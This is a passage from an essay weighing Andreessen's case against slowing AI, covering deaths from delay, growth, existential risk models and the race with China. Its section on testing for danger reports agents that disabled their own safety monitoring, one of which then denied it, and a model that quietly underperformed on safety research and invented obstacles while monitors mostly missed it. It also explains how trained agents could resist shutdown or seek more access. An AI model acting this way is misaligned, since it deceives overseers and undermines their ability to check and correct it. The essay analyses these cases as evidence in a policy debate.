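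He could reply that releasing the cars early saves more people than it kills. That is a reasonable defense, but it relies on comparing the number of deaths and drops the accusation of murder. A government could defend a slowdown in the same way if the slowdown saved more people than it killed.

Andreessen could also blame deaths from the misuse of AI on the criminals responsible. But by the same reasoning, a legislator who slowed AI could blame deaths from delay on the disease. His answer also doesn't cover accidents, which involve no criminal.

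Foot would judge deaths from haste more harshly than deaths from delay. She says we may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. Making the substance starts a new sequence of events that kills someone, while not making it allows an existing one to continue.

Andreessen can fairly object that a rule this strict seems to forbid vaccines, since some vaccines rarely kill people. But a good vaccine lowers the risk of death for nearly everyone who takes it, which gives them a reason to accept it. He and his critics disagree about whether rapid AI development also makes nearly everyone safer.

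People's judgments of such cases also depend on what they compare them with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% preferred to save the 200. When the researchers described the same certain outcome as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. Andreessen starts from a world in which the life-saving AI already exists, so every delay looks like taking something away from patients. If he started from the present, the same delay, with the same number of deaths, would look like a benefit that arrives late.

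McMahan himself doubts that the way a person brings about an outcome could matter more than a whole human life. Andreessen could use this doubt to set aside the difference between killing and letting die, and argue that only the number of deaths matters. He would then have to count the deaths that faster AI development might cause as well as those caused by delay.

### Is growth a duty?

The manifesto also contains a broader argument that doesn't rely on the claim that delay is murder. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". Without growth, he says, a society stagnates, its members fight over what there is, and it declines, collapses and ultimately dies. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He expects population and resources to run into limits, which leaves technology as the only lasting source. He concludes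 that advancing it is "one of the most virtuous things that we can do".

Andreessen supports his argument with the claim that the world's population "may already be shrinking", which is wrong. In 2023 it was growing by around 70 million people a year. His argument can still hold, because the United Nations expects the population to peak later this century.

His claim that everything good comes from growth is a bigger problem. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared income and life expectancy across countries in different decades. People in richer countries generally lived longer, but people at the same income lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Preston estimated that rising income explained only about 10 to 25% of the gain in world life expectancy between those decades. Most of the rest probably came from better medicine and public health, such as vaccines, antibiotics and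 campaigns against malaria.

This is good evidence that technology improves lives, but rather poor evidence that growth is the source of everything good, since poor countries gained a great deal from inventions before they became rich. It also doesn't support Andreessen's preference for markets, because governments and international agencies ran many of those campaigns.

Slow growth doesn't necessarily shorten lives. Japan's economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s, yet its life expectancy rose by about five years between 1990 and 2020, to around 84. But Japan could use medicines invented in other countries, so we can't learn much from its experience about what would happen if the whole world stopped inventing things.

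Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value their innovations created. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Andreessen presents this as proof that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

If the estimate is roughly right, the public loses far more than investors do when a useful technology arrives late, which supports Andreessen's argument. But Nordhaus estimated an average over the whole American economy, which doesn't show that every technology does good. His figure also doesn't subtract harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Andreessen lists Nordhaus among the manifesto's "patron saints", but Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, has long argued for a carbon tax because market prices leave out the damage that emissions do.

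Tyler Cowen makes a more careful case for growth in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. He argues that small differences in growth rates compound into enormous differences in wealth. If the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, he says, the country would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. He also thinks the welfare of people in the distant future matters about as much as ours, so he gives growth great moral weight.

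But Cowen wants *sustainable* growth, in a measure of wealth that includes leisure and the environment, and he thinks nearly absolute human rights limit how we may pursue it. A government may not kill innocent people to raise growth, and it should avoid risks that could end growth altogether. Cowen wants AI development to continue, but someone who shared his principles and thought AI was likely to destroy civilization could conclude the opposite.

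### Speed and direction

Other writers disagreed about how seriously to take the manifesto as a creed. James Pethokoukis, in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, calls it "cartoonish" to accuse Andreessen of blind faith in a problem-free world, since Andreessen hopes only for "the best fallen humanity can do". This is fair, though Andreessen also writes that technology can solve every material problem. Buterin counts the economists Noah Smith and Robin Hanson among the manifesto's more positive readers.

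Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, complained that Andreessen was repeating the techno-optimism of the 1990s as if nobody had learned anything since. The columnist Ezra Klein called the manifesto's outlook "reactionary futurism". Klein has long wanted America to build more housing and clean energy, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition to growth.

Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, told 404 Media that they objected to employers using machines to force them into factories and lower their wages, not to technology itself. Andreessen uses "Luddites" as an insult, and his argument about growth barely accounts for people who want a technology but object to how its owners use it.

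Buterin makes this distinction central to his reply. He agrees with Andreessen that delay is extremely harmful. He says the two world wars are visible on a chart of life expectancy over the last century, but improvements in food, sanitation and medicine outweigh them. He also shares some of Andreessen's suspicion of people who want less growth, because fears of overpopulation helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilization in India.

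Vitalik Buterin disagrees that markets will choose the right technologies on their own. People repaired the ozone layer through an international agreement, and decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for better solar panels. He proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers, an approach he calls "d/acc", for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. His examples include faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that this isn't simply a call to stop, slow down or go faster.

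Under Buterin's approach, a government could limit the training of the largest models while spending more on vaccines and air filters, and it might save lives overall despite the delay to AI. But the government would have to predict which technologies favor defense, and Buterin admits that many are hard to classify. For example, a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus.

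Buterin writes that when one version of our technology causes a problem, the next version often fixes it, provided that people make the effort. With smog and the ozone layer, people had years to notice the damage and respond. He treats AI as a special case because he thinks it might leave nobody alive to build the next version.

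## Why Andreessen dismisses existential risk, and what changes if it is counted

Andreessen's fifth premise is that no danger from AI is large enough to outweigh the deaths a slowdown would cause. He supports it in the June essay, which his firm a16z published, by arguing that AI can't want to kill anyone, that nobody can test the claim that it might, that the people who make the claim have bad motives, and that "alignment" is a cover for censorship.

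### Can something that isn't alive have goals?

Andreessen writes that AI "doesn't have goals" and "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, but AI has no such history, and he thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He made much the same argument in August 2025, when he explained why AI "is best understood as code" in a podcast that his firm reposted as Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*.

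Andreessen is right that we shouldn't assume AI has an animal's instincts, but a system can steer towards an outcome without being alive. A chess program has no wish to win, yet if you block one line of attack, it finds another, and it will probably beat you. When safety researchers talk about an AI's goals, they mostly mean that the system picks actions that lead to a particular result, and picks different ones when something gets in the way.

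Developers train AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, partly by rewarding them for finishing. This strengthens whatever habits lead to finished tasks, including ones the developers didn't intend. Some steps, such as gaining more access or avoiding interruption, help with almost any task. An agent could therefore resist being shut down without fearing death, because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. Whether training produces habits strong enough to be dangerous is an empirical question, and it can't be settled by pointing out that AI isn't alive.

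Christoph Janz, an investor in AI startups, agrees with everything Andreessen says about the benefits of AI. But in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, he suggests that Andreessen's "not alive" sentence contains an unusually large number of questionable assumptions. He retells a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Today's language models would probably understand that nobody wants this, but the story still shows that an AI could kill people without hating them.

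Alan Jacobs, in his notes on Andreessen, points out that Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" but treats AI as only code when he discusses danger. If code can act compassionately without being alive, it can presumably act destructively too. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects to Andreessen's reasoning. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris thought Andreessen had misunderstood the alignment problem, according to Summify's summary of their conversation.

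### Testing for danger

Andreessen reasonably asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The prediction that AI will cause human extinction can't be tested directly, because nobody would survive to report a positive result. But people who worry about AI also make smaller predictions that researchers can check, for example that AI systems will pursue aims their developers didn't intend, hide that they are doing so, and interfere with oversight.

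Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving as of October 16. On October 20 the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

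OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is more informative because it includes a comparison. The company gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and didn't say it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Staff had also seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

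Toasters don't do this, but the result is very far from showing that AI will kill everyone. The weaker work coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. Quietly doing a bad job on such a task isn't an attempt to seize power, and it is little evidence of whether an AI could succeed in one. OpenAI also caught the problem and published it, much as Andreessen might expect a company to deal with a faulty product. But it didn't find the exact cause, so it can't be sure that later models won't do the same thing more often or hide it better.

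Andreessen doesn't say what evidence would change his mind. If no evidence would, his confidence that AI is safe is no more scientific than the fear he criticizes.

### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

Andreessen explains his opponents' motives by analogy with Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they sincerely thought it was destroying society, while bootleggers got rich because the ban removed their legal competitors. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who really believe in existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out startups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and which left them bigger.

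He also counts professional safety researchers as bootleggers because they "are paid to be doomers". Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gives as evidence of people paid to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

The events of 2026 test this theory better than anything available in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that when Amodei outlined a law in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

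Some of the plan fits that charge. Large companies can afford outside evaluators and mandatory risk assessments more easily than a startup that is about to reach the frontier. The waiting period fits it badly. A bootlegger wants rules that hurt competitors, but a waiting period hurts the leader most, since rivals can use the time to catch up. Tabarrok, though a critic of the FDA, also doubts that capture explains support for a pause. Self-interest is still a possible explanation, because a leading company might like a rule that froze everyone in their current positions. But it less easily explains why 1,100 AI company employees signed the July letter, since many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

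In any case, the bootleggers' profits didn't make alcohol harmless, just as a16z's investments don't make Andreessen wrong.

He goes further and calls AI risk a cult, like earlier groups that expected the world to be transformed and themselves to be proved right. His own essay also predicts a transformation, including "a material utopia", but that is no reason to reject the essay. He explains why some AI builders share the fear by quoting a remark he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, they exaggerate the danger to make their work sound important, so we should judge them by what they do. That was a strong point in 2023, when they signed warnings and kept building. It is weaker now that Anthropic has delayed a training run, although Anthropic and the other builders are all still developing more powerful models.

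### Is alignment a form of censorship?

In his argument about speech, Andreessen concedes that every platform has to ban some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he says he watched the demands on trust and safety teams in social media grow without end, and he expects the same to happen to the people who work on AI alignment. He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because it will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world". This helps explain why "trust and safety" is on the same list of enemies as "existential risk".

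Andreessen is partly right, because the methods that train a model to refuse requests for nerve gas recipes could also train it to avoid criticizing a government. But he calls the slippery slope "an inevitability", and social media has since become less restrictive. Musk cut Twitter's trust and safety staff after he bought the company in 2022. Meta, where Andreessen is a director, ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025.

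Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, objected in 2023 that Andreessen merges concern about what chatbots are allowed to say with the separate concern of whether people can control systems more capable than themselves. Researchers worried about losing control of AI had used the word "alignment" for years, though Andreessen thinks it is a newer term brought in by people worried about social harms. Jacobs adds that different people hold the two concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in extinction from AI, does not champion speech codes.

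Andreessen also asks whose values an AI should have, a difficult question for anyone who works on alignment. But if AI is going to control everything, it matters a great deal that it does what somebody intends. The endlessly patient AI tutor he describes would also need to be aligned.

### How much risk would a delay have to remove?

Andreessen hasn't given a good reason to treat the risk of extinction as zero, so it belongs in the calculation along with the deaths from delay, though none of this shows that the risk is high.

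The break-even risk reduction is the fall in the chance of human extinction at which a delay saves as many expected lives as it costs. To find it, divide the deaths from delay by the world's population, about 8.2 billion. For a one-year delay:

| What AI would eventually do | Deaths from delay | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a tenth of deaths, with a quarter of the delay reaching patients | 1.5 million | 0.02 percentage points |
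| Prevent a tenth of deaths, with all of the delay reaching patients | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| Prevent every death, with all of the delay reaching patients | 60 million | 0.7 percentage points |

A year's delay that causes 6 million deaths is worth it if it cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to below 4.93%. This calculation includes only people alive now and counts each death equally, regardless of age. It also assumes that the fall in risk lasts. A delay that only moved the same catastrophe from 2035 to 2036 would give everyone another year of life but wouldn't save them.

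Because these thresholds are low, Andreessen can't reject a slowdown just by pointing to millions of deaths. But nobody can measure a fall in existential risk of 0.07 percentage points, and if nobody did useful safety research during the extra year, 6 million people might die for no benefit. People who want a slowdown need to explain what developers would do with the time.

### Future generations

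The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" contains the best-known argument for counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom estimated that our part of the universe could support at least 10²³ people at a time. Delaying colonization would lose an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, so on this view deaths from delay hardly matter.

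Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who favors acceleration, thinks this argument works for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave an empty planet, but an AI that did so would still exist and could build a civilization that spread through space in our place. Barnett thinks this would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive today but wouldn't destroy the long-term future, so we should compare their deaths with the lives that AI could save. Some people reply that an AI civilization might have no conscious members and so no value. Barnett sees no good reason to think that only biological brains can matter morally.

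Even if he is right about this, faster AI development isn't automatically better. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people might die in the meantime. That assumes AI would soon prevent most deaths. If it would prevent 6 million a year, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths, and cutting the risk by about 0.7 points would be enough to offset them, so the ten-year delay he rejects would be worth accepting.

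Barnett also doubts that a delay would reduce the risk much. Planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good argument about accidents that kill a few people at a time, but it doesn't cover Buterin's special case, an accident that leaves nobody to learn from it.

### What if AI could make lives much longer?

Bostrom himself makes the strongest case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people alive today and supposes that AI far beyond human ability could stop aging. People would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 now. If the only choice is to launch such an AI immediately or never, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

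That figure depends heavily on two assumptions. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%. And almost nobody in the debate has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. His formula can be rearranged into a simple rule, which is to keep waiting as long as

p × r > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. The yearly risk of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The left side is how much safer the launch becomes each year, and the right side is roughly the chance of dying before the launch.

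In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best waiting time rises and then falls as safety research gets faster. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and research cuts it by only 1% of its current level each year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. The best wait is about eight months at 10% a year and 2.6 years at 50%, but only 1.3 years at 90%, because researchers finish most of the work quickly.

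Bostrom's treatment of ordinary deaths favors speed. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he sets the annual death rate, m₀, at a constant 2.5%. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year in today's population, more than three times the real number. With the real death rate, about 0.75%, the eight-month wait becomes roughly 11 years. Eleven years is an overestimate, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but short delays would still cause fewer deaths than his model implies.

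Bostrom also argues that the best time to pause is late, when developers have the finished system and can study it directly. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a scenario of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, a month's pause at the start removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, while a pause after about month 16 makes things worse. By then the existing model is dangerous, so pausing exposes people to it for longer. Pausing late can still be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects, but nobody knows yet how much they will.

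In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". Bostrom is more cautious than this suggests. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he leaves future generations out of it.

### Longer lives or more money?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk we should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In one of his models, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty. If it loses value slowly, society should accept a risk of up to 35%. Under assumptions that Jones finds more plausible, the limit is between about 2% and 5%, and even infinite wealth raises it only to between about 3% and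 7%.

The limit rises to between 26% and 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Extra years of life don't lose value as you get more of them, the way extra cars do. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". This supports Andreessen's decision to argue from deaths, but it undermines his argument from growth, because growth alone would justify very little risk of extinction.

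Jones compares using AI with not using it, and notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. Someone could put a high value on longer lives and still want governments to spend far more on safety.

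### What if only one country slows down?

Andreessen could accept all of this and still oppose a slowdown because of China. He says the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control its population and plans to spread that system abroad through 5G networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. He wants the West to win the AI race, as Ronald Reagan set out to win the Cold War.

This is his best argument against a slowdown by the United States alone. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on safety and still be first. If they wait longer, a Chinese company may build the most dangerous systems, and American safety work might not affect those systems. Bostrom warns that a pause could push development towards "less scrupulous actors" or less cooperative countries. The risk of extinction might then fall by less than the break-even amount, or rise. Bostrom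 prefers that the leading company use up its lead on safety, but he thinks any lead is now only a few months long.

The argument is weaker if Andreessen is wrong that AI has no goals. Reaching superhuman AI first doesn't protect Americans if they can't control it. He also writes that AI "is like air" and will be everywhere, which makes it hard to see how either the United States or China could dominate it for long.

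The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, agrees that an American slowdown wouldn't be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. The group estimates that if Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

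Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Harris thought in 2023 that a worldwide halt was unlikely because the incentives to continue were too strong. Bostrom worries that countries would cheat or that a temporary ban would become permanent. But he thinks a limited deal might work, in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle.
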